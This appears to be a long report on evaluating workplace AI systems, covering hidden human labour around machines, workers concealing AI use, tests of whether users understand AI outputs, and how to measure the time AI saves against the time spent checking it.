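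The janitors described dropping their own rounds to deal with a stalled robot or a spill. One complained that the robots added ten minutes to the routine. Most had no training, so they had to radio one of the few trained managers about each fault. Even the best trained manager, whom Kang and Fox call Antoni, was unsure of the job. The administrators had given him a checklist of fourteen maintenance tasks, and he circled five that nobody had taught him. He and the robot company's technician rarely worked on the same days. To find out whether the technician had been, Antoni would park a faulty robot in the storage closet, rest an unused scrubber on top of it, and check later whether the scrubber had moved. This would not appear in a maintenance log or in an interview with the administrators, who said the robots added to existing cleaning.

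*Patchwork* (Fox and colleagues, 2023) draws on observation and interviews at two sites where people work with waste. Fox and colleagues use the term patchwork for the human labour that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does in practice. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a paper on shop workers, lists the three forms of patchwork they describe: compensating for the machine's failures, observing it, and collaborating with it. For example, people mop up the water a floor cleaner leaves behind, or turn a bottle so that a recycling robot can grip it.

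Samantha Shorey and Dominique Montiel Valle spent dozens of hours over two years at a recycling plant where robots pick valuable plastics off a conveyor belt, according to Moody College of Communication's *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them*. The robots are meant to run unattended, but a sorter stands beside them nearly all the time to collect what they drop or miss. Sorters check the machines every ten minutes and have built their own tools to free trapped rubbish. The training manual covers none of this work, and their pay has not changed. Most of the sorters speak Spanish, as does Montiel Valle, who visited weekly. A researcher who spoke only English would probably have talked to supervisors instead. Shorey had earlier reviewed 50 news articles on automation in recycling and found that none included a worker's point of view.

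Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Essential Labor*, report that the plant runs an average of one extra day a month to make up for time spent on problems with the machines. Patchwork tends to leave little other evidence. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) argues that patchwork conceals the shortcomings it makes up for, and so conceals the worker too. For example, a manager who sees a clean floor has no reason to ask who mopped it. An evaluator can uncover this work by asking each person what would go wrong if they spent a day doing only what their job description requires.

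The airport research is seriously limited by the fact that the robots arrived at the same time as the pandemic. The airport had 79 janitors before the pandemic and about ten in its early months. Those working there during the study said they had each taken on two or three extra tasks, both to cover for missing colleagues and to look after the robots. These accounts don't show how much of the extra work the robots caused. The ten-minute figure comes from one person's complaint, not a measurement, and Kang and Fox give the length of the study in months but not the total hours observed.

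It is also uncertain how far the idea extends beyond physical machines. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) applies it to people who catch mistranslations in permit and benefit applications, and notes that designers present such work as temporary. The caseworkers at the benefits office do similar work, but it is harder to notice than a puddle because a corrected sentence shows no sign that anyone corrected it.

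### More work that nobody asked for

A janitor with a mop knows that the robot has caused extra work, but people are less likely to notice extra work that they enjoy and chose to take on. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company whose roughly 200 employees had broad access to generative AI tools. Ye told Laura Counts of the university's business school that they had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work or increases it. Their study lasted eight months and included more than 40 interviews. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, it ran from April to December 2025, and the researchers were on site two days a week. That would be roughly 70 days, far more than anyone spent at Duke, although neither account gives the hours.

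Ye attended meetings, watched how people moved between tasks, and interviewed them about how they did their work and what they now attempted that they would not have tried before. Employees had widened their range of tasks by taking on work that used to belong to somebody else or that nobody would have done. They filled pauses in the day with prompts, sending them over lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also did more at once, running AI in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting, and some had several AI agents working at the same time.

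Ye was most surprised that people described momentum and a sense of being able to do more when they talked about using AI moment by moment, but some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back over their work as a whole. This complicates the advice to ask about a specific recent case, which is a good way to uncover the steps in a task but might have produced mostly enthusiasm at this company. An interviewer needs to ask about last week's task and also how the person felt at the end of the day.

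The study had no comparison group without AI, and Counts describes it as still in progress. The evidence of evening work must come largely from what people said, since an observer in the office cannot see someone typing a prompt at home. Ye expects a cycle in which faster work raises expectations, which push people to do still more, until tiredness leads to mistakes. That is plausible, but the published accounts give no figures for hours, errors or burnout. It is also hard to know how voluntary the extra work was, because employees whose colleagues have all widened their jobs may feel pressure to do the same even if no manager asks.

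Task metrics would probably have looked excellent throughout, and managers who could see more output from the same staff might reasonably have called that a success. The metrics would not have shown that staff were working through their lunch breaks.

### What people keep from their managers

The hidden work described so far went unnoticed because nobody looked for it or thought to mention it. People also hide things on purpose, which can mislead an evaluator. An AI system looks less useful than it is if staff hide how much time it saves them, and more useful than it is if they hide the time they spend correcting it.

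*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) examines 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, in which some workers described hiding their AI use from employers or clients. The AI company Anthropic collected and published the transcripts, and its model, Claude, conducted the interviews. One software developer finished a task in 16 minutes, didn't tell the employer and used the rest of the day to make a long weekend. The developers on that team shared their AI tools openly with each other but hid them from management. Some consultants also hid their AI use from clients who paid a fixed price.

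A project lead at a software company said that colleagues relied on AI notes of meetings and that some had stopped attending. But the notes left out tasks people had agreed to do and turned passing remarks into tasks, so the project lead checked and corrected them. Anyone who read the corrected notes would think the software had done well. Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that much of the labour AI removes from a finished piece of work comes back as prompting, checking and repair that nobody sees.

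Hiding AI use can take effort. One worker said they stripped the filler from AI-written reports, replaced words they would not normally use and sometimes added a grammatical mistake, so that colleagues would know a human was involved. An early-years educator gave an AI examples of their own observations of children and had it write new ones in the same style for parents. They deleted dashes that might reveal the AI use, told no colleagues, and worried that somebody would notice the drop in quality if the educator went back to writing observations without it.

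Their reasons were often sensible. Van Nuenen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who disclosed their AI use risked losing trust and seeming less competent or less motivated. Inexperienced workers tend to gain the most from AI, but their unaided ability is also most in question, so they have the most to lose by admitting they use it. Other workers feared setting a standard, and the one who added mistakes did so partly because colleagues would start to expect perfection. Ye's account of rising expectations suggests this fear is realistic. A caseworker who reports that drafts save two hours a day may reasonably expect more claims the following month.

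Many people do not think of leaving their AI use unmentioned as concealment. Van Nuenen and colleagues separated cases about a worker's identity, such as whether a message sounds like its sender, from cases about labour, such as how much effort or attention went into it. They counted 464 identity cases in which people created or allowed a misleading impression and 344 in which they resisted doing so, compared with 822 and 50 for labour. They suggest that the difference is partly because other people can detect AI-sounding prose, while no software can detect missing effort. Managers who judge staff by finished work also rarely ask how it was produced.

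When using AI would break the rules, "Do you use AI?" is a poor question for an evaluator to ask, because it will get a defensive answer. Caseworkers will find it easier to say what new colleagues need to know about the drafts, or which letters they would never send without redoing the sum. The evaluator should also ask people at the same level about each other's habits in general terms, since they usually know things their manager doesn't.

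### Letting an AI ask the questions

The obvious advantage of an AI interviewer is that it can interview many people. At 10 to 15 minutes each, Anthropic's 1,250 interviews took about 200 to 300 hours, which would be months of work for one human interviewer. The AI followed a question plan that Anthropic's researchers had approved, so the questions didn't drift over time. It also had no power to punish anyone and no stake in whether they were good at their jobs. Van Nuenen and colleagues think this helps to explain why people told it things they kept from managers and clients.

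They may be right, but the data cannot show whether they are, because no human interviewer put the same questions to a similar group. The participants were also talking to someone outside their workplace, through an online platform, and might have told a human stranger about the long weekend too. If an employer runs the interviews on its own system, workers have good reason to wonder who will read the transcripts, and any advantage in candour could disappear.

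An AI interviewer of this kind also cannot observe the workplace. Kang and Fox learned about the scrubber on the faulty robot by spending a morning with Antoni. A short chat about his use of technology might have missed it, because he would have had to think it worth mentioning. Van Nuenen and colleagues acknowledge that they have people's accounts of their work, not observations of it. The participants came from platforms where people do small tasks for pay, and the largest groups in the main sample worked in education, computing and the arts. There were probably few janitors or recycling sorters among them.

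Using AI to code the answers raises a further problem, because reporting only its overall agreement with human coders can hide poor agreement on one category. Van Nuenen and colleagues had a language model label all the transcripts, then had two people label 50 of them without seeing its choices. The model agreed with the two coders on 83% and 86% of judgements about whether, and how clearly, each kind of concealment was present. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers use kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Overall, kappa was 0.66 and 0.70, which is respectable, but it was only about 0.25 for one of the five categories, whether workers could account for where their work came from.

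A large organisation could use AI interviews to learn which complaints are common and in which departments, and then send someone to observe the work there. In a benefits office with five caseworkers, talking to them directly is simpler.

### Permission, fear and the single site

An evaluator normally needs the employer's permission to enter a workplace, and the employer can use that permission to steer the research. Staff had to accompany Kang and Fox at all times beyond the airport's security checkpoint, and the researchers got the private room for the workshops through the lead manager. Before starting, an evaluator should get written agreement that they may choose whom to approach, visit any shift and report what they find without the sponsor's approval. If the employer refuses any of these terms, the evaluator should report the refusal in the findings. Employers who agree to all of them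 are probably not typical, since those with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse.

People also behave differently when somebody is watching. A caseworker who usually approves drafts at a glance may read every line when an evaluator is present. The evaluator would then overestimate the time spent on checking and miss the careless approvals. Staying longer helps because few people can keep up a change in behaviour for weeks. Thirty hours divided among many nurses gives each of them little time to get used to an observer. The evaluator can also compare how long caseworkers usually take to approve a draft after opening it on days with and without an observer. If the time is six minutes with an observer and forty seconds without one, the field notes record more careful checking than caseworkers normally do.

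Fear of reprisal is harder to deal with. One airport janitor was wary of speaking at first, even though the workforce had a union, but later said the airport should have hired two people instead of buying a machine. Most workshop participants were worried about their jobs, though the administrators believed they had already resolved those fears. Kang and Fox changed the names of every person and organisation, but that is not enough in an office of five, where everybody will know which caseworker handles the disability claims. The evaluator can also combine answers, leave out identifying details and let people see what will be written about them before the manager does.

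Even an anonymous finding can do harm. If an evaluator reports that caseworkers keep a private list of the system's usual mistakes, the manager may ban the list without fixing the mistakes. It is safer to report the need the list meets, and to ask the caseworkers first whether they want anyone to know about the list.

A field study of one workplace can show that something happens and how, but not how common it is. The researchers at Duke, the airport and the recycling plant were also interested in overlooked labour from the start, and a site where the machines worked without it would have given them little to publish. The mechanism may carry over to another workplace if the conditions that produced it are there too. Nurses read charts because they had to defend an unexplained score to someone with more authority. A caseworker who must justify an unexplained award to an angry claimant is in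 a similar position. The technology company is a weaker guide to the benefits office, because its employees could invent new projects for themselves, whereas caseworkers can only decide the claims that people send in. If caseworkers' workload grows, it will more likely be because a manager has seen that letters take less time and cut a post.

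## Testing whether users understand what the system gives them

An evaluator who watches people work will see them hesitate, call a colleague or start again. Misunderstanding is harder to see, because a claimant who has misread a letter usually doesn't know it. The evaluator has to test for it by showing people an output, asking what it means and what they will do about it, and comparing their answers with the facts of the case.

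### How a correct output misleads people

Some confusion starts before the system produces anything, when people leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. Suppose the benefits office adds a chatbot to its website. A claimant asks whether a new part-time job will reduce their award, and doesn't mention that an adult son has moved back in. An answer that is correct for the question as asked can still be wrong for this household, because the son's return may also affect the award.

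Users can also misread scores. If each draft letter is labelled "confidence 90", one caseworker may think that nine in ten such drafts have the right amount, and another that the system could read 90% of the file. Verbal labels are just as easy to misread. Only about one in five of the high-risk sepsis warnings at Duke University Hospital was correct, which few newcomers would guess from the phrase "high risk".

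People may also be unable to tell advice from a decision. A claimant reads "we estimate your award at £410 a month; you may send further evidence" and waits for the final letter, not realising that this was it and that the time limit for an appeal has started. A caseworker whose screen shows "recommended: refuse" may not know whether they are free to disagree. If the screen shows "unable to assess", the cause could be a missing payslip or a software fault, and the caseworker needs to know which before acting.

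### The model alone and the model with a user

Andrew Bean and colleagues measured how far people fall short of the model they are using. Their study, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as a source of medical advice for the public. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the design. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Nearly 1,300 people had to name the likely condition and choose the next step, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a language model or whatever they preferred, which for most was a search engine.

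The researchers also gave the ten scenarios directly to the three models, GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models on their own identified the condition 95% of the time and the right next step 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right next step about 44% of the time. People using search tools identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than the chatbot users, who were also no better at choosing the next step.

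People using the chatbot scored about 60 percentage points lower than the models alone at naming the condition, but only 12 points lower at choosing the next step, where the models alone were wrong nearly half the time. Someone who understood and followed the chatbot's advice perfectly would still often have gone to the wrong place. That part of the poor result comes from the models failing at the task, and an evaluator who reported only the 44% would blame users for it.

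The conversations help to explain the rest. The researchers read 30 of them, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. In one pair of conversations, two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. The model correctly told the one who had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" to seek help immediately. The other described a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it was a migraine and recommended resting in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked how quickly the pain came on. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that in other cases people misunderstood or ignored good advice.

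Thirty conversations are too few to say how common each of these causes is. The participants were also acting out illnesses they did not have, and a person with a real headache might describe it better, or panic and describe it worse. Lack of medical training is not the whole explanation, though. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a 2024 trial with 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, even though the model did well alone.

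Bean and colleagues concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predict the problems that real users bring, which may be their most useful finding for an evaluator. The benefits office therefore can't replace claimants in its tests with a second language model that simulates them, however cheap that would be.

### When the system gives no answer

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), an older study of a quite different kind of AI, examined what happens when a system gives no answer. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and a result could take ten weeks. Google built a system that could detect the eye disease with more than 90%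 accuracy, in principle within ten minutes. The researchers watched and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones to protect its accuracy. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. An accuracy figure that covers only accepted images leaves out the rejected ones. If the system rejects a fifth of images and reads 90% of the rest correctly, only 72 in every 100 lead to a correct answer that day.

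Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed no disease. Slow connections added to the wait. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and one nurse described patients who had been waiting since six in the morning while the clinic screened ten people in two hours.

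"Ungradable" described a photograph, but the procedure treated it as a reason to refer the patient. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team changed this procedure during the study. The model stayed the same, but eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. Beede also reports that the system let nurses identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner.

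*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reported a later trial in Thailand that did better by the usual measures. It covered 7,651 patients up to March 2020 and found 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. Retinal specialists re-read every image as a safety measure, so the trial still depended on specialists, who were in short supply in Thailand. A comment in The Lancet Digital Health, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), noted that problems with cameras, operators and slow internet still had no validated solutions. Google has since announced a partnership to support about a million AI-assisted screenings in Thailand over ten years. Evaluators should still include cases the system will refuse in every test, and follow each until somebody resolves it, even though image recognition has improved since 2020 and the rejection rate comes from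 one early system.

### Asking people what it means

A comprehension test for the benefits office needs people like those who receive its letters, including some who read English with difficulty. Doshi-Velez and Glassman, in *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, argue that the best evaluators are users working on tasks they care about, in their own circumstances, and that studies with assigned tasks are second best. The quality of a summary, for instance, depends on what the reader needs it for. The office can therefore invite claimants to bring a letter they have received. It also needs to assign some letters, because it is hard to compare how well people understand if everyone has read a different one.

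In a think-aloud session, a claimant reads the letter or uses the chatbot and says whatever comes to mind, while the evaluator mostly keeps quiet. If the claimant stops talking, the evaluator can ask "What are you thinking now?" but not "Did you see the date at the bottom?", because that gives the answer away. A handful of sessions can show that some people take "applicable amount" to mean the sum they will receive, but not how many do. Talking also slows readers down and may make them more careful than they would be at home, so these sessions are unsuitable for measuring reading time.

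To find out how common a misreading is, the evaluator needs more people and fixed questions, with the answers worked out from the file beforehand. For a decision letter these might be:

- What has the office decided, and is the decision final?
- How much will you get, and from when?
- What will you do next, and by what date?
- What would you do if you thought this was wrong?

People should answer in their own words before they see any options, because a list can remind them of an appeal they would never have thought of. Asking "Is this letter clear?" is a poor substitute, since a person who has confidently misread the letter will say yes. After they have answered, it is useful to ask how sure they are, because claimants who are wrong but sure will not ring the telephone team and so never appear in the call figures. Some of the letters are real, so the evaluator should correct any misunderstanding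 before the person goes home.

Testers need to score users' answers about their next step consistently. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) sorted a model's medical advice into ten actions, from watching and waiting to calling an ambulance. Harada tested only the model, but a similar list would work for what people say they will do. The office's list might include doing nothing, sending a document and lodging an appeal.

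Suppose 50 claimants each read a different letter, and 48 of the letters are correct. Of the 48 people with correct letters, 33 name the right next step and 15 don't. The comprehension failure rate is therefore 31%, among letters that count as successes under the office's accuracy target. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 44%, but even 18% would justify rewriting the letters. The evaluator should report the two people with wrong letters separately. One of them may have noticed that the amount was odd and planned to query it, which is useful to know but shouldn't count as a success for the system.

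The office can't tell from this whether its AI system is to blame, because letters from caseworkers may have confused just as many people. Bean and colleagues needed a group who used ordinary sources to show that chatbots did no better. The office could make a similar comparison by having a caseworker write letters for some of the same claims and randomly assigning which version each person reads.

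Doshi-Velez and Glassman point out that a reader can dismiss an irrelevant sentence in a summary but can't notice what the summary leaves out, a problem that these questions can miss. An evaluator can check for this by asking caseworkers a question that the file answers and the draft doesn't, and seeing whether they open the file. Doshi-Velez and Glassman propose that users check each output against their own needs, with interfaces that make this easier. They accept that this means "significant validation labor" for the user, and an office that adopted the proposal would have to count that labour as part of the verification burden.

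Users' stated intentions also need to be checked against their behaviour, and system logs can help. The useful events to log are signs of trouble, such as a draft that a caseworker opens and discards, text copied into an old template, or a chatbot conversation that stops halfway. A person may leave a chatbot because they have given up or because they already have their answer, so a log works best with a short follow-up question. The log also has to include the people who gave up. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 encounters with an online symptom checker in 2025, comparing a structured questionnaire with a conversational version. It counted only completed encounters, so it misses anyone who got confused and closed the page.

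### Panels, scripts and field tests

FRAME, the testing hub at Virginia State University, would do this on a much larger scale. Schwartz and Waters describe two streams of testing that use the same scenarios. In one, software runs scripted conversations with the system to measure how well it performs in ideal conditions. In the other, thousands of participants attempt the same tasks however they like. Participants note how they phrased a request, when they became confused and when they gave up or switched tools. The software also logs whether they ignored the system, overrode it or went back to their old way of working. Human scorers and a language model then label both streams by the same rules, so that differences between them indicate what changes when real people use the system.

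FRAME would turn Bean's comparison into a standing service, which is a sensible design. One weakness is that it relies on participants to report their own confusion, so it will miss anyone who misreads an answer without realising it. FRAME also still appears to be a proposal, because Schwartz and Waters leave the formulas for their measures until later and their March 2026 white paper contains no trial results.

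The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published results from a smaller programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which Schwartz and Waters helped to design. Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. NIST gave the applications fixed prompts, had people try to make them break their rules, and ran field tests in which people used them for an ordinary purpose. One application planned meals. Field testers told it their dietary needs, talked to it until they felt they had what they wanted, then filled in a questionnaire.

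NIST (2025) scored the applications from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk that an application was not valid and reliable. The meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 2.80 in the field. An application for discussing television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29 on the fixed prompts and 4.29 in the field. These differences arise partly because only the field score includes users' opinions. Users of the meal planner saw less risk than the trained annotators who read the conversations (2.03 against 3.56), while users of the television application saw more (5.00 against 3.58). At least in these two cases, neither fixed prompts nor trained annotators could have replaced the users' own opinions.

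The questionnaire comes close to a comprehension test. Testers reported whether the information was easy to understand, how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal, and why. But NIST's published example scores use the answers about helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, satisfaction and broken requirements, not those about ease of understanding or preparing the meal. A tester could also find the information easy to understand and still misunderstand it. An evaluator could reuse the question about the meal and add one with a right answer, such as which ingredient the tester must avoid. NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for evaluations of this kind in September 2026.

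### Whether better systems will remove the problem

The models in Bean's study were among the best of late 2024, but newer ones have since overtaken them, so its percentages do not describe current chatbots. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that better medical knowledge would not have helped much, because the models already had it and the "problem was interaction with people". His argument is limited, because a model can also learn to ask good follow-up questions, or a designer can tell it to.

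The best evidence for this comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. It randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to five versions of a medical chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, using either a doctor's standard questions or questions they improvised. A list counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included one the person had received from a health professional. By this measure, the four versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, with no significant difference between standard and improvised questions.

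This result is encouraging for cases where users leave out important facts. A chatbot that had asked the second headache patient how suddenly the pain started might have given the right advice, and the benefits office's chatbot could ask every claimant who else is in their household. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and did not test how users interpreted it. A person shown five possible diagnoses still has to decide whether to call an ambulance, and one difficulty for Bean's participants was choosing between good and bad suggestions.

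Studies of newer models leave the same question open. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies among ten invented cases, one more than the National Health Service's symptom checker. But their recommendations were sometimes unclear, and no member of the public had to act on them. *DischargeBench* (2026) tested whether models could explain to patients what to do after leaving hospital. The best model, GPT-5.5, covered about 70% of the necessary topics, so patients would lack some of the information they need even if they understood everything it told them. The patients in the study were simulated, and given Bean's results, it would be unwise to use their comprehension scores to predict what real patients would learn.

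Two trials from 2026 involved real patients. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which researchers offered to 5,960 American adults, compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. People who used the guided versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians also judged those conversations more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, so the improvement was not only in how people felt. But the survey came straight after the conversation, and people who had confidently misunderstood the chatbot would also feel prepared.

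*Directional AI Advice* (2026) found that patients with access to a chatbot became less compliant, both in their stated intentions and in their observed behaviour. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, and the estimated effect on users was about five times the average across everyone offered it. The study attributes the direction of the change to the cautious rules that developers build into chatbots, whose aims may differ from those of a health system. These patients may have understood the chatbot well, so an evaluator who sees people depart from official advice should ask them what they thought the advice was before recording the departure as confusion.

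Some of the office's problems should shrink as its supplier improves the system's design. An update can also create new problems, for example by making letters longer or changing what "unable to assess" covers. The office can check for both effects by asking a new group of claimants the same questions after each major change.

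## Measuring the time the system saves and the time it takes

Even a caseworker who fully understands a draft letter needs time to decide whether it is right. People tend to count the minutes a system saves on writing if they like it, and the minutes they lose to checking if they don't. An evaluator needs to measure both, for the same people over the same weeks.

### The account for one desk

For the person using the system, the time account comes down to one sum:

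*net gain = time saved on the task − time spent preparing inputs, checking, correcting and waiting*

Suppose the drafts at the benefits office make each letter nine minutes quicker to write. Over 200 letters a week, that saves 30 hours. If caseworkers spend three minutes checking each draft, checking takes 10 hours, so the net saving is 20 hours a week, or roughly half a full-time post.

How much time the office saves or loses depends mostly on how carefully they check the drafts. If they gave every draft the full fifteen-minute check, the office would lose 20 hours a week.

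| Minutes spent checking each draft | Hours saved on writing | Hours spent checking | Net hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | +30 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| 9 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 15 | 30 | 50 | −20 |

An office that stops checking the system's output altogether will show the largest net time saving, so the net figure alone is a poor guide to whether the system is working well.

The table leaves out some smaller tasks and delays. Someone may have to scan paper payslips before the system can read a claim. Correcting the week's eight wrong drafts at fifteen minutes each would take two hours, if the caseworkers found them all. Waiting for a draft adds time only if the caseworker can't do other work meanwhile. The table needs separate lines for time that claimants or colleagues lose.

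The result can also depend on when the evaluator measures. I.M. Matters (2025) reports on 66 primary care clinicians who volunteered to use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. After ten days, their after-hours work had risen by 32%, but by day 50 it was 42% below its starting level. Volunteers may be more willing than most to persist through early difficulties, so a system that everyone has to use could take longer to start saving time.

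### Why checking has no obvious end

Checking time is the hardest item in the account to measure. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, explains why in Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). People usually know when something they are making is finished or good enough, but a person checking somebody else's work doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like.

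A caseworker checking a draft letter that awards a claimant £410 a month can redo the sum in two minutes. The sum may be right but the rent figure wrong, so they also open the tenancy agreement. Even if the rent is right, an adult son's income may need to be counted, and the rule about adult sons may have changed in April. The caseworker may find no mistake because they looked in the wrong place. If they do find one, they have to correct it, check the correction, and wonder what else is wrong. In practice they stop when they run out of time or feel confident, and the letter may still be wrong.

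Checks that rarely find anything are also discouraging, and Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more work.

Harder tasks probably make this worse. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, followed students and staff at a German institute over six months. In the last round, 23 people attempted four mathematical problems of rising difficulty. The share of correct answers fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest. People were also less confident on the harder problems that they could prove an AI's answer correct. These results suggest that people may find it hardest to check an answer when it is most likely to be wrong, but the study was a small pilot with no comparison group, so it can't show that AI caused any of this.

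Low checking time can mean that the output is easy to check or that nobody is checking it. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it.

An evaluator can tell the two apart by recording what the checks achieve as well as how long they take. The benefits office could compare the accuracy of the unchecked drafts with that of the letters it sends. If both are 96%, ten hours of checking a week have corrected nothing. If caseworkers catch six of the eight wrong drafts, each catch takes 100 minutes of checking, and the manager can decide whether preventing a wrongly stopped award is worth that time, which it very likely is.

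### Asking people how much time they save

Surveys are the easiest way to estimate both the time saved and the time taken, and they produce the most quoted numbers. Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform, surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, respondents said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week but that they spent 6.4 hours a week making it usable. That included 2.3 hours giving it context, such as which of several files was the latest, 2.2 hours supervising its output and 1.7 hours debugging mistakes.

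Subtracting one figure from the other gives a net gain of 4.6 hours, but this may count corrections twice, because someone who says that AI saves them 11 hours a week may already have allowed for the time they spend correcting it. The hours are also guesses, and Glean, the vendor that published them, has a commercial interest in persuading buyers that their present tools waste time. The survey is still decent evidence that people notice this work and can name its parts.

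Adding a comparison group makes estimates of time saved a little more reliable. In the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, civil servants in twelve departments estimated that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits system, then surveyed 1,716 of its own Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) put the saving at 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, after adjusting for differences such as job, grade and keenness on AI. The two figures come from different groups of staff, so the gap doesn't measure how far users exaggerate. DWP also had no measurements from before the trial, and managers and peers had helped to choose who got a licence. No frontline Jobcentre staff took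 part, so the 19-minute figure is weak evidence of how much time Copilot would save caseworkers.

A diary is better than a survey in one respect, because people write about a particular task soon after doing it. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) asked staff with Copilot licences to record every use over one week. They noted how long each task took and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot. If somebody didn't use the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts sensibly counted the whole time as a loss. For example, ten minutes spent on slides that were never used counted as a loss of ten minutes, even if making them by hand would have taken forty.

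This rule is too harsh on new tasks, some of which must have been worth doing, but it is better than the usual practice of counting every output as a saving. Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary, and the analysts had to remove entries in which people had mixed up minutes and hours.

The least reliable number in such a diary is the estimate of how long the task would have taken without the system, because nobody has timed it. The department therefore watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that spreadsheet analysis took longer with Copilot and was less accurate, although the diaries had suggested a saving. People using Copilot made slides seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Eleven people are too few to establish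 how much time Copilot saves, but the results show that the diaries needed checking.

Doctors are no better at judging how much time they save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians with an AI scribe, of whom 86.5% believed they were spending less time on documentation. These physicians were no more likely to have saved time than the others. On average, the scribe did save a little time, about 30 seconds of documentation per scheduled hour for every ten percentage points of extra use.

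### Letting a coin decide

If people choose when to use AI, they will mostly choose the tasks it is good at, and comparing tasks done with and without it will overstate the time it saves. Random assignment prevents this. The worker first describes the task, and a random method such as a coin toss then decides whether they may use AI for it.

METR's trial of early 2025 is the best-known example. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers did the work and reported their total time, which included writing prompts, reading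 and repairing the AI's code, and making any changes a colleague asked for on review.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast time savings of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before random assignment because AI can inflate other measures of output. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, but a developer using AI may write longer code for the same job or split one change into several. The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time and whether they followed the rules.

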